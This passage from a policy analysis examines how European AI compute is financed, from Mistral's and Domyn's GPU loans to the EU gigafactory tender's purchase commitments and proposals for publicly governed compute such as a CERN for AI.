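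On the illustrative cluster's terms, 8% interest and five equal yearly payments, Mistral would owe about $208 million a year. Its annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscriptions over a full year, passed $400 million in February 2026. Loan payments would take about half of that before Mistral paid for staff or electricity. The company aimed to reach $1 billion by the end of the year, which would reduce the share to about a fifth. Mistral had also raised more than $3 billion from shareholders, so it had other money to draw on if revenue fell short.

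In August Mistral began selling computing time in data centres that it has yet to build. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that customers buy "European Compute Units" and commit for around five years with no early exit. The first five customers were the chip-equipment maker ASML, the travel-technology firm Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. Mistral can show these commitments to lenders. Stanciuc notes that ASML is also a large shareholder in Mistral, so its order is weaker evidence of market demand than an outsider's would be. The orders are still the best answer so far to AK Wien's question about where the demand is, because large European companies have accepted the risk that the machines arrive late.

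The biggest customer for Mistral's European GPU capacity may be American. In July Microsoft agreed to use part of it in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). Microsoft is the kind of tenant that makes chip loans cheap. But European customers will be able to use Microsoft's share of the capacity only if Microsoft resells it to them.

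In September Mistral raised €3 billion more, this time by selling shares at a valuation of over €21 billion. Samsung led the round, and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund and Luxembourg also invested. So Mistral, the borrower with the strongest revenue, did not rely on debt alone, and some of its new shareholders were public investors.

Mistral will probably have to borrow again. The Bruyères-le-Châtel loan brought its capacity to 44 megawatts, and the company wants 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 and up to a gigawatt by 2030. At $19 million per megawatt, a gigawatt would cost about $19 billion. Mistral is also a partner in a planned 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris with Nvidia, Bpifrance and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. The partners expected to start construction in late 2026 and open the campus by 2028.

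### Domyn and Colosseum

Sharka founded Domyn in Milan in 2016 under the name iGenius. In August 2026 the company raised about $1.1 billion, about 10% in equity and 90% in debt, according to *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt* (Stanciuc, 2026). The split comes from the start-up news site Sifted, whose headline, "AI model maker Domyn raises over $1bn", appears in vcbacked.co's *VC Funding Digest* (2026). In June Domyn had declined to give Reuters details of its funding but named G42, Eurizon Capital, Rabobank and BNY as backers, according to *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year* (Marchandon). A US filing from March, listed in Innolope's *Domyn SpA*, records only $10 million.

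Domyn's round was smaller than the €1.7 billion Mistral raised in September 2025, although the headline on Stanciuc's article calls Domyn's the largest AI round in Europe. The article's text says only "one of the largest". Ineffable Intelligence, a British start-up, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, as UKTN's *Ineffable Intelligence secures £814m seed round* (2026) reported. Domyn raised the same total, but only about $110 million of it was equity. Nscale's GPU loan was larger than Domyn's debt.

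Most of the money is for Colosseum, a supercomputer in southern Italy. Stanciuc describes 80 Nvidia GB200 NVL72 cabinets of 72 GPUs each, or 5,760 GPUs in total. In *iGenius AI supercomputer*, Domyn calls the machine Europe's largest AI supercomputer and says it is for models with more than a trillion parameters. Mistral's site near Paris has 13,800 newer chips, more than twice as many as Colosseum.

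Domyn's performance figure of 115 exaflops is probably for running models, and Colosseum would be slower at training them, which is what Domyn advertises it for. The figure works out at about 20 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) per chip. Sweden's Mimer will manage about 17.5 petaflops per chip when running models and 10 when training them.

The reported power draw of about 7 megawatts looks low. Vertiv's design for Colosseum can supply 132 kilowatts to each cabinet, according to Converge Digest's *Vertiv, NVIDIA, and iGenius Launch Colosseum AI Supercomputer* (2025), so 80 cabinets could draw about 10.6 megawatts. The cabinets may draw less than the maximum, or the figure may describe an earlier plan, since it already appeared in April 2025 in Chen's *Vertiv, Nvidia and iGenius to build AI supercomputer in Italy*. Even at 10.6 megawatts, Colosseum would have only about a quarter of the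 capacity that Mistral reached with its loan.

Colosseum is also a counterexample to the argument from speed. Chen expected it to operate in 2025, and Vertiv gave the same year for its deployment. Yet Domyn's website, which lists press coverage from as late as October 2025, still says that its products will "soon" run on the machine. Raising the money was also slow. The site cites a June 2025 report in an Italian newspaper that Domyn was close to completing a round of nearly €1 billion, but the completed financing was not reported until fourteen months later. A private builder can move quickly once it has the money, but a young company may need more than a year to raise it.

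### Whether Domyn can repay

The terms of Domyn's debt are not public. If the company had borrowed the full $990 million on the illustrative terms, it would owe about $250 million a year. Interest alone, at 8%, would come to $79 million. Trade reports cited by Stanciuc put Domyn's annual recurring revenue in the tens of millions.

| | Mistral | Domyn |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | $830 million | About $990 million |
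| Reported chips | 13,800 | 5,760 |
| Debt per chip | $60,000 | $172,000 |
| Yearly debt service on the illustrative terms | $208 million | $248 million |
| Reported recurring revenue | Over $400 million | Tens of millions |
| Debt service compared with that revenue | About half | At least two and a half times |

The debt per chip suggests that the 80 cabinets are only part of what the loan will pay for. If they were all of it, Domyn would have to rent out each chip 80% of the time at more than $6 an hour to meet its debt service, before paying for electricity. At the illustrative cluster's cost of €50,000 per accelerator, $1.1 billion would buy nearly 19,000 accelerators, over three times as many as Domyn has described. A machine of that size could repay the loan if Domyn sold 80% of its accelerator-hours at €2.50 each, but that would require sales of about €330 million a year, and Domyn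 would first need to find most of the customers.

Sharka told Sifted's *Startup Europe* podcast that Domyn was "a few quarters away from $1bn" in annual recurring revenue. The company also aims for €1 billion in revenue within three years. If he is right, debt service of $250 million would take about a quarter of its revenue. Mistral has grown on that scale, raising its recurring revenue from $20 million to over $400 million in a single year. The lenders may also have seen customer contracts that outsiders have not. If the debt is a delayed-draw loan, Domyn need not borrow all of it until the customers have signed.

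These replies are reasonable, but they all depend on contracts that nobody outside the deal can check. Domyn's models do not clearly justify expecting such growth. The company has compared its larger model with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, American models from 2024. Customers would have to value ownership enough to give up the abilities of newer models.

Domyn's wider plan is to spend $10 billion over three years on a supercomputer in Italy with Nvidia and G42, Sergie reported. If it borrowed 90% of that on the illustrative terms, debt service would reach about $2.25 billion a year, nearly twice the revenue it hopes to have by then. G42 or new shareholders would presumably have to put in much of the money, and the founders would then give up some of the control that borrowing was meant to protect.

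Sharka has suggested that Domyn can do some of its most demanding work on public machines. The European Commission chose a consortium of Domyn and Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation to build an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters, which gives it access to EuroHPC's supercomputers. According to Marchandon, Sharka told Reuters that this network already gives Europe what it needs, because training a leading model takes far less compute than serving hundreds of millions of users. If so, Domyn does not need a billion dollars of debt to train its next model, and the loan makes sense only if customers pay to use the machine afterwards.

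## The case for public money as a guaranteed customer

Domyn's lenders depend on customers that nobody outside the deal can identify. The EU plans to be one of the customers for the AI gigafactories, a set of much larger sites. Private consortia will build and run them, mostly with private money, and the EU and its member states will promise in advance to buy part of the computing time. Lenders would then have at least one customer that is almost certain to pay.

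### From four sites to seven

At a Paris summit in February 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for four gigafactories (Fortune, 2025). By December the Commission was planning up to five sites for the same €20 billion. The July 2026 call for tenders offers support for up to seven, and the Commission hopes for €30 billion in total. With seven sites, the average would be about €4.3 billion each, down from €5 billion in the original plan.

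EuroHPC had no legal power to support AI gigafactories, so the Commission proposed an amendment in July 2025, and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted it on 16 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert). *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) is based on the premise that the next generation of leading models will need sites with at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the biggest AI Factories. The *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, 2026) requires four medium sites to reach 75,000 H100 equivalents each and three large ones to reach 100,000 each. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, and other press reports gave 100,000 chips as the minimum for every site. That figure is too high for the medium sites, and because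 the targets are in H100 equivalents, a site with newer chips will need far fewer of them.

### The Commission's reasons

The Commission gives several reasons for getting involved. One is that the AI Factories can mainly train middle-sized models. A Commission report from June 2026, quoted by McNeil, warned of the legal and practical risks of relying on American cloud companies. *Statement by President von der Leyen at the G20 Summit* added the social aim of giving researchers, start-ups and hospitals large computing resources on affordable terms. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) also promised access across all member states, under specific conditions.

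The EU should buy computing time instead of building the machines mainly because of the cost. EuroHPC estimates that a gigafactory needs at least €4–5 billion, more than ten times the price of the public supercomputer LUMI-AI. It wants a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" in which public authorities act only as an anchor customer, a large early buyer whose commitment makes a project financeable. Lenders charged CoreWeave far less when Meta was the customer, and the EU and its member states should be at least as reliable as Meta.

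### How the purchase works

The regulation allows the EU to support a gigafactory in two ways. It can pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure and own that part of the machine for at least five years, or it can commit to buying computing time worth up to the same amount. Either way, the participating states must at least match what the EU spends, and the consortium pays for everything else, including the running costs. For the July call, EuroHPC chose to buy computing time.

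Bidders quote a price per hour for each type of chip they will install. A winning consortium signs a contract and has at most 18 months to get the first chips running. Public payments begin once the machine passes a technical audit and continue for five years. If the machine is late, the payments start late, so the consortium and its lenders carry the whole construction risk. The payments are for services "procured and available", which suggests taxpayers will pay for the reserved time even if few people use it.

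The contracting authorities are buying managed platforms and AI services rather than bare chips. In the first phase, half of the computing time at the medium sites and 60% at the large ones will go to platforms on which developers build and train models, and the rest to ready-made AI services for public administrations and small companies. The operator therefore has to employ software and support staff as well as engineers, and some of the public money will pay for them. The EU's share of the computing time is free for public bodies, for certain EU-funded research by companies, and for the innovation work of small and growing firms. Free access makes heavy use likely, but that use will be little evidence of what those users would have been willing to pay.

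The price list applies for the whole contract. If the market rent for a chip halves after two years, the public authorities will still pay the original price, which is why the contract has value to a lender. The EU has some protection in the second phase, when the price for a given amount of computing must not exceed the original bid.

### Committed and hoped-for money

Some parts of the €30 billion headline figure are much more certain than others. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget. Up to €4 billion more depends on the budget that starts in 2028, which the member states and the European Parliament have yet to agree on. The states are supposed to match both amounts, for a public total of up to €10 billion. The Commission hopes private investors will add the remaining €20 billion.

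| | Medium site | Large site | All seven sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size in phase one (H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| EU money committed for phase one | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Minimum size after phase two | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Further EU money if the next budget allows | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million | Up to €4 billion |

Even with the states' matching €1 billion, the money for phase one comes to only a fifteenth of the headline figure. It also supports much smaller machines than the name "gigafactory" suggests. A medium gigafactory in phase one could be barely larger than Germany's existing Jupiter supercomputer, which has about 24,000 H100 equivalents.

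The 17% cap could also reduce the EU's contribution. A large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing infrastructure to receive the full €1 billion over both phases. If it spent €5 billion, it could get at most €850 million from the EU.

Member states have been slow to provide their half of the guarantee. Eighteen had signed the joint purchasing agreement by the time of the call, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The regulation required governments to commit their money before the call opened, but the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking let those without a finished 2026 budget make a provisional commitment and confirm it six weeks before bids were due. On 5 November the Joint Undertaking postponed the deadline for the medium sites by about two months so that governments could complete their budgets.

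Eight days later, EU leaders met in Dublin for their first summit on AI. The gigafactory plan had stalled by then, according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). After the meeting, von der Leyen said that Europe needed €500 billion for computing power and its own leading models, among other things. trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) reported that she expected the money to come from private investment and the next EU budget, and that she would present a proposal for financing technological sovereignty. Her statement gave bidders no new funding commitment to show a bank, and the €1 billion committed to gigafactories is 0.2% of the €500 billion.

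### What a public customer does for a loan

Suppose the illustrative cluster from earlier qualified for this support and its entire cost of €1,000 million counted as computing infrastructure. The EU could commit to €170 million of purchases, and the states would add another €170 million. Over five years, the combined €340 million would come to €68 million a year, about 30% of the cluster's annual debt service of €225 million.

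The 30% figure overstates the benefit, because public users take up time that the operator might otherwise sell. At €2.50 an hour, €68 million buys about 27 million accelerator-hours a year, or 16% of the cluster's capacity. The effect on the loan depends on whether those hours would otherwise have gone unsold.

| | No public customer | Public hours replace private sales | Public hours fill idle time |
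|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hours sold | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| Yearly revenue | €350 million | €350 million | €418 million |
| Coverage ratio | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.55 |
| Fall in private revenue that brings coverage down to one | 16% | 19% | 35% |

The last column is a best case, since a cluster that sells 96% of its hours has almost no time for repairs. In the middle column, the public contract secures a fifth of the income but does not change the coverage ratio. The safer tenant might still make the loan cheaper.

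A public customer cannot fund such a project alone. If nobody else bought time, the €68 million would not quite cover the cluster's €70 million of operating costs. An idle machine would use less electricity, which would lower those costs, but the lenders would still get almost nothing.

Phase one offers less than this. A large site would receive €400 million from the EU and the states together, or €80 million a year. If its first 40,000 H100 equivalents cost €2 billion (40% of €5 billion), and it borrowed 90% of that on the illustrative terms, it would owe about €450 million a year. The public payments would cover about 18% of this debt service. A cautious bank will lend against the phase-one payments and ignore phase two until the EU has a budget.

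### Bidders and timetable

EuroHPC originally planned to close the whole call on 12 November 2026 and make awards by early 2027 (ERA Portal Austria, 2026), but bids for the large sites were due on 3 December, and bids for the medium sites are due on 4 February 2027. The Commission wants the gigafactories to be operating by mid-2028 (Stan, 2026). To meet that date, a consortium that needed the full 18 months to build would have to sign its contract around the end of 2026, which is impossible for the medium sites.

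Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the neoclouds Nscale and Verda, and the energy-storage company Skeleton have teamed up to bid for a gigafactory across several Nordic and Baltic countries. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, named sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia, with one in Sweden still to be chosen. Under the tender rules, at least one site must reach 75,000 H100 equivalents by itself. The EU then divides its purchases among eligible sites, generally in proportion to their chips if only one site reaches that size.

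Spain's bid brings together the state technology company SETT, the government of Catalonia, Telefónica, the builder ACS, the bank Santander and the AI company Multiverse Computing. In September it was far from meeting the EU's deadlines, according to Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). Polarise (2026), the Düsseldorf neocloud, also said it would bid in a consortium.

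German companies have found it especially hard to agree. The cloud company Ionos first worked on a bid with Deutsche Telekom, SAP, Siemens and the retail group Schwarz, but the five could not agree on a joint approach, and Ionos turned to the builder Hochtief instead (heise online's *EU funding*). Telekom and Schwarz later held advanced talks about their own bid, according to heise online's *Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Group*. On 4 December 2026, the day after bids for the large sites were due, *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (Seyfferth, 2026) cited a report in the newspaper Handelsblatt that Ionos and Vodafone had left Hochtief's consortium.

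Ionos's chief executive, Achim Weiß, had complained about the funding before. He said the project was dead if there was only €4 billion for five gigafactories, or €800 million per site, according to osna.fm's *German IT Leaders Cast Doubt on AI Gigafactory Plans Amid Funding Gap*. Weiß was negotiating in public, so he had reason to exaggerate, but the EU now offers even less per site. Its current ceiling of €5 billion for seven gigafactories is about €714 million each, of which only €143 million is firm.

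### American cloud firms as customers

The public authorities will buy only a minority of the computing time, so each consortium needs other large customers. In *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the European think tank Open Future points out that the tender rules allow global cloud companies to be anchor customers. These companies may run their part of the capacity themselves, and the services they sell from it "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Open Future objects that the firms with enough demand to make such sites viable will probably include those whose dominance the programme is meant to reduce. Hyperscalers already lease much of Europe's new data-centre space.

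In the illustrative cluster, public customers supply a fifth of the revenue, so the other four fifths could come from an American company renting chips. European firms that used that company's service would be as exposed to American law as they are now, but the chips would belong to a consortium led by a European-controlled company. If the US government ordered the American company to stop serving Europeans, the consortium could eventually rent the chips to someone else, provided it survived the loss of most of its income.

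In March 2026 the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) asked EuroHPC to exclude any consortium in which a non-European hyperscaler held a dominant or controlling position. The final rules partly meet this request. Europeans must control the company that leads each consortium, but a hyperscaler may still be its biggest customer.

EuroHPC accepts that a site may start with a small number of such large customers, but it asks bidders for a "clear, proportionate and time-bound strategy" to bring in more of Europe's AI companies and industry. Bidders must also plan to run the site on European-controlled cloud and AI software by the fourth year of operation. They may propose European chips as well, once those are good enough.

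Some safeguards are firmer. The consortium must screen every end user, including those who come through a hyperscaler. A public governance body must approve access agreements with foreign entities that raise security concerns, and it can block a change of ownership or a major financial restructuring.

The safeguards cover who uses the machine, but they do not ensure that its customers become more European. The bidder sets the timetable for finding new customers, and EuroHPC judges the plan when it scores the bids. If the European software arrives at the end of the fourth year, only one year of phase-one payments will remain, leaving the EU little money to withhold from an operator that has fallen behind. A limit on any one customer's share, lowered each year, would be easier to enforce. It would also make the first loan harder to get, since lenders much prefer a single large customer such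 as Microsoft to fifty start-ups.

Open Future also objects more broadly that, by buying time in advance, the EU is betting that European developers will want very large central sites, and is steering them towards that kind of AI. The bet is risky because forecasts of demand differ widely. Bidders do have to show evidence of interest, such as letters of intent or signed contracts. A signed contract is good evidence, but a letter of intent is weaker because the customer can sign one without committing to buy.

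### Grants, purchases, guarantees and shares

A purchase commitment is one way to use public money. The alternatives distribute gains and losses very differently, as the illustrative cluster shows when the public commits the same €340 million in each case.

With a grant, the public pays before the machine runs, and the consortium needs to borrow only €560 million. Under the regulation, the public would also get computing time in proportion to its share of the cost, which is 34% here. Over five years that comes to almost 300 million accelerator-hours at about €1.14 each, less than half the €2.50 it would pay under a purchase commitment. The hours cost less because the public takes the risk that the machine never works, and because the consortium pays to run the whole machine but earns no rent on the public's third. The public also owns whatever value remains in its part at the end. If the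 consortium takes that part over, it must give the EU computing time of equal value. Under a purchase commitment, the consortium keeps the chips and their remaining value.

A loan guarantee costs the state nothing unless the borrower defaults. In the earlier example, the company defaulted after three years owing €402 million, and the chips sold for €250 million. If the state had promised to absorb the first €340 million of losses, it would have paid the full €152 million shortfall. If it had agreed to share losses with the lenders in proportion to the part of the loan it backed, it would have paid about €57 million. A guarantee reduces the lenders' risk and lowers the owners' interest rate, but the public gets no computing time unless the contract provides for it.

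A state that bought shares for €340 million, alongside the owners' €100 million, would hold 77% of the company, and the founders would lose control. The state would receive about €108 million a year if all went to plan, and it could decide who used the cluster. With a loan of only €560 million, the same sale of chips after three years would just about repay the lenders and leave the shareholders with nothing.

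| | When the public pays | Public gain if the project succeeds | Public loss if demand collapses | Who else benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Before the machine runs | Computing time and part of the machine | Most of the money, apart from its share of ageing chips | The consortium, which borrows less |
| Purchase commitment | Over five years, once it runs | Computing time at a fixed price | The difference between the fixed price and a lower market price | Lenders, and owners through cheaper debt |
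| Loan guarantee | Only after a default | A fee, if it charges one | Up to the guaranteed sum | Lenders, and owners through cheaper debt |
| Equity stake | Before the machine runs | Profits and votes | Up to the whole stake | Lenders, who are repaid first |

Of the four options, a purchase commitment best protects a government from paying for an unfinished machine, except for a guarantee that is never called. It also spreads the cost over several budgets. But the public gets fewer computing hours than a grant would buy and owns nothing when the contract ends.

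The EU can combine these instruments. The regulation allows investments through InvestEU, a programme that uses the EU budget to guarantee loans and other financing. In December 2025 the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, signed a memorandum with the European Commission that commits it to advise would-be bidders on turning their concepts into "bankable projects". The bank may co-finance projects later, but the memorandum does not commit it to lend.

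If the EIB lent the illustrative cluster its €900 million at 4% instead of 8%, the cluster would save about €23 million a year. That is a third of what the public purchases would bring in, but the bank would take no computing time in return.

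## The case for publicly governed compute

The gigafactory contracts will give public bodies a fixed share of computing time for five years, plus vetoes over some foreign users and changes of ownership. Supporters of publicly governed compute want a broader say that lasts beyond a purchase contract.

Supporters of publicly governed compute argue that the public should help decide how the machines are used, for three reasons: some people doing valuable work cannot afford market rent, private owners give access to whoever can pay, and private sites already depend on public grids, land and guarantees. Critics can dispute each reason, and someone who accepts all three might still want much less public control than supporters do.

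### Work that cannot pay the rent

In *Computing Commons*, a report from Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Vipra (2025) warn that AI safety research and public-sector uses might be neglected because they do not match commercial priorities. Basic research may be neglected too, because a discovery that anyone can use may earn little for the laboratory that made it. Small languages offer few customers, but the Barcelona Supercomputing Center used a public machine to train Alia, a model for Spanish and four of Spain's other official languages. Independent safety testers have no product to sell, so they may be less able to pay for compute than AI developers testing their own models.

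An economist might argue that the government should give researchers money for computing rather than run the machines itself. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that most researchers and start-ups need only a small group of GPUs. At the illustrative cluster's price of €2.50 an hour, 64 accelerators running all year would cost €1.4 million. Few university laboratories could pay that, but a ministry easily could, and it could give researchers vouchers to spend with a supplier of their choice. India similarly subsidises approved users of commercial clouds.

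Davies and Vipra warn that such subsidies may mostly benefit the dominant cloud companies, and that they do nothing to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. A voucher is also useless if no provider has computing time to sell. If one tenant has rented a whole cluster for five years, a university cannot get time on it at any reasonable price. This is a serious problem for a project that needs thousands of linked chips at once, such as training a public language model, but it matters much less for small jobs, which almost any cloud can run.

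It is unclear how much valuable work goes undone for lack of compute. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, argues that any large public project should begin by finding out which institutions need compute and how much they need. It adds that existing public programmes often lack good rules for allocating the compute they have.

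### Rationing by price

An indebted owner has to sell computing time to customers who pay well and reliably, because its lenders insist on it. Defenders of private ownership see this as an advantage, since a company that pays €2.50 an hour has more reason to use the time carefully than a user who gets it free. Public allocation can be unfair too. Davies and Vipra found that public programmes risk serving a small circle of researchers and businesses who already know how to use them.

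Private companies also give some compute away. In October 2026 the European Commission invited them to pledge models, computing capacity, data or training to scientists. Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and the Novo Nordisk Foundation were among the first to sign up, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Donors must show sustained support that goes beyond their direct commercial interests.

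These gifts are useful, but the donor decides how much to give and can stop giving. Nvidia also gains when young scientists learn to program its chips. Dependence on donors is most troubling in safety testing, because a laboratory that relies on a developer's free compute may hesitate to publish unfavourable results about that developer's models. Independent testers therefore have a better claim to a guaranteed share of computing time than most other users.

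### Grids, land and the Rostock data centre

In parts of Europe, developers wait years for a grid connection. Data centres could account for about 10% of the growth in EU electricity demand up to 2030, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Kapoor. Housing, electric vehicles and factories switching from gas to electricity need the same cables and substations. Kapoor argues that choosing who gets connected first is political because it also determines who gets economic opportunities.

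Factories and data centres both use the grid and pay network charges and taxes. But communities have traditionally provided land and infrastructure for factories because they brought many jobs, and a data centre brings few. This gives communities a reason to ask for a say over who uses a data centre, even though nobody asks for a say over a factory's customers.

The retail group Schwarz, which owns Lidl, plans to invest up to €5.6 billion in the site near Rostock. The site could use as much electricity as about 600,000 households but should create only around 120 permanent jobs. The household figure assumes that the site constantly draws its initial 240 megawatts, or about 2.1 terawatt-hours a year, and that each household uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year. If the site ran at 80% on average, it would use as much electricity as 480,000 households. The jobs figure excludes construction workers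 and any jobs at companies that use the computing time, though many of those companies will probably be elsewhere.

The people of Rostock may get other benefits. Schwarz plans to use renewable electricity in normal operation and a closed-loop cooling system, and the waste heat could warm homes in the city. Kapoor does not oppose the project, but he wants governments to demand such benefits and to make developers help pay for grid expansion and add renewable generation. More places will face the same negotiation as data centres are built farther from major cities. European data centres delivered between 2022 and 2025 are on average 46 kilometres from a major city, compared with 175 kilometres for those planned for 2026–28.

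A data centre's heavy use of the grid is a good reason to impose conditions on energy, such as paying for a substation or supplying heat. Public funding is a better reason to require free computing time, which would not help a household in Rostock waiting for a heat pump connection if it went to a university in Munich. The case for requiring a private site to reserve computing time is much weaker if the site pays its full share of the grid's costs and takes no subsidy or guarantee.

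### What the proposals would own, and who would decide

Supporters of public governance disagree about how much the public needs to own. Sieker and colleagues think that control matters more than ownership, so a private company could run public infrastructure under public rules. They rank projects on a six-level "gradient of publicness", from companies that release open software to systems in which the data, model and computing are all public. The EU's AI Factories are on level three and Alia is on level six. The ranking is rough. They put OLMo, an open model from the American Allen Institute for AI, on level five because it supposedly relies on commercial computing, but they say in the same white paper that the institute trained it on LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland.

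*European Public AI Policy Brief* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026) applies these ideas to the gigafactories. It proposes that each site serve many kinds of client instead of a single anchor customer, store open datasets and models permanently, and run models as a public service. A site with many small clients would be harder to finance, for the reasons given earlier, and the white paper deliberately leaves out the economics of deployment.

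The white paper also draws on a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator for a "public option" in AI. The US government would fund, own and operate data centres, cloud services and datasets alongside the private market. It would also regulate private AI companies with market power somewhat like utilities, for example by making them serve all customers on equal terms. A European government could adopt the equal-terms rule without building anything. The rule would protect a start-up from a cloud company that favours its own AI products, but it would not help a laboratory that cannot afford the standard price.

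Davies and Vipra compare several models instead of recommending one. A government can build general scientific supercomputers, build machines specifically for AI, support a network of smaller centres, or subsidise the use of private clouds. Each has a weakness. Building general machines may spread money too thinly, and building machines for AI may entrench the dominant chip supplier. Nobody has yet tried a network of small centres on a very large scale. Whatever the model, Davies and Vipra want independent bodies to help manage it and allocate computing time by published criteria. Their members would come from universities, civil society and smaller companies as well as large technology firms.

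The most expensive plan devoted to AI alone is modelled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European states run together. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Building CERN for AI* that it would cost €30–35 billion over three years. About €25 billion of that would go on data centres, enough for almost six gigafactories at the average planned price. The laboratory would rent out spare capacity and license some of its models, but most of the early funding would have to come from the EU, national governments and private partners.

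Representatives of member countries would form this laboratory's board, with votes partly weighted by what each country had paid. Major decisions would need a large majority. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer open political control to a board that looks neutral but attracts hidden influence. To limit interference, they would leave daily decisions to the director and have two boards of independent experts advise the politicians. They also acknowledge that AI chips last about four years on average. If half of the €25 billion went on chips, replacing them that often would cost more than €3 billion a year.

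EuroStack is a plan for Europe to build its own technology at every level, from chips to cloud services. It covers much more than AI, but it includes public computing capacity. CEPS's *A bold proposal to build the ‘EuroStack’* (2025), written by two people who also co-wrote the main report on the idea, calls for a fund of about €300 billion over a decade from governments, philanthropies and private companies. In an earlier pitch, EuroStack (2025) objected to calling a data centre sovereign just because it is in Europe when a hyperscaler still owns it.

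Open Future's *EuroStack* (2025) welcomes the report but asks who would carry out its proposals. The report suggests an independent body modelled on the European Central Bank. Such a body could plan decades ahead, but it would move decisions about access further from voters, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of democratic control. Open Future also doubts that private and public money are interchangeable, because venture capitalists seek the highest profit.

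| Plan | What the public would own | Who would decide | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI | Some machines, but not necessarily all | A public institution, or several, coordinating other bodies | Governments, often with private partners |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Anything from a supercomputer to nothing, depending on the model | Public agencies with independent advisory bodies | Governments, sometimes with companies or users |
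| CERN for AI | Data centres and models | Member countries, advised by experts | The EU, member countries and companies |
| EuroStack | Public computing capacity, within a much wider programme | Not settled, possibly an independent body | A €300 billion public and private fund |
| American public option | Data centres, cloud services and datasets | The government | The government |

The European plans are less independent of one another than the table suggests. Bertelsmann Stiftung commissioned the white paper, the policy brief and the EuroStack report, and it helps fund Open Future. The plans' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

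### What Europe has started

The Commission has so far chosen a project much smaller than a CERN for AI. In November 2025 it launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a "virtual institute" that links existing researchers. In *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*, the Commission promised €600 million for dedicated time on the gigafactories, with priority for EU-funded research. An academic advisory board will help steer RAISE, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026).

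RAISE will create no new physical institute, and the €600 million comes out of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, as Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* reported. Scientists are in effect paying for the machines with money that could have funded other research. The Science|Business opinion article *The European Commission is playing with words* called for a real pan-European research centre instead.

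Seven countries took a step in that direction on 2 December 2026, when they launched a non-profit laboratory for open AI research in Paris with the Commission's support. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the public-private venture will have more than €1 billion in initial funding and should start work in the second quarter of 2027. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report, adds that the countries would pool 100 million GPU-hours a year. That would keep about 14,000 chips in use 80% of the time, roughly as many as Mistral has near Paris. If the laboratory had to pay €2.50 per GPU-hour, this computing time would cost €250 million a year and use up €1 billion in four years, leaving nothing for salaries.

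### Ways to share out the time

In *scientific review*, experts rank applications by merit. This suits basic research, but it is slow and favours laboratories practised at writing proposals. A hospital with a useful but scientifically dull project would probably be rejected.

A *quota* gives each group a fixed share of computing time. EuroHPC reserves half of its capacity for researchers based in the EU and lets member states control the rest, according to Davies and Vipra. Quotas are predictable and easy to check, but one group may run out of time while another leaves its share unused.

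A public operator can also ration by *price* and charge less than the market rate. Even a low price encourages users to give back hours they do not need. But it also shuts out anyone with no budget, unless they get vouchers.

Britain is moving towards allocation by *public mission*. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* directs computing time to national research priorities and guarantees some to the AI Security Institute, which can then start testing new advanced models as soon as they appear. The weakness is that ministers choose the missions, and the next government may choose different ones.

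These methods can be combined. A fixed quota for safety testing, scientific review for research and a small fee for companies would avoid the worst faults of each, but would require more administration.

### Board seats, open models and audits

A public seat on a private operator's board provides information but little control. The public director would see the accounts and hear early about a planned sale, but the other directors could outvote them. Directors usually also have to act in the company's interest, which may conflict with giving away computing hours. A separate allocation board would protect public users better, if the contract obliges the operator to carry out that board's decisions.

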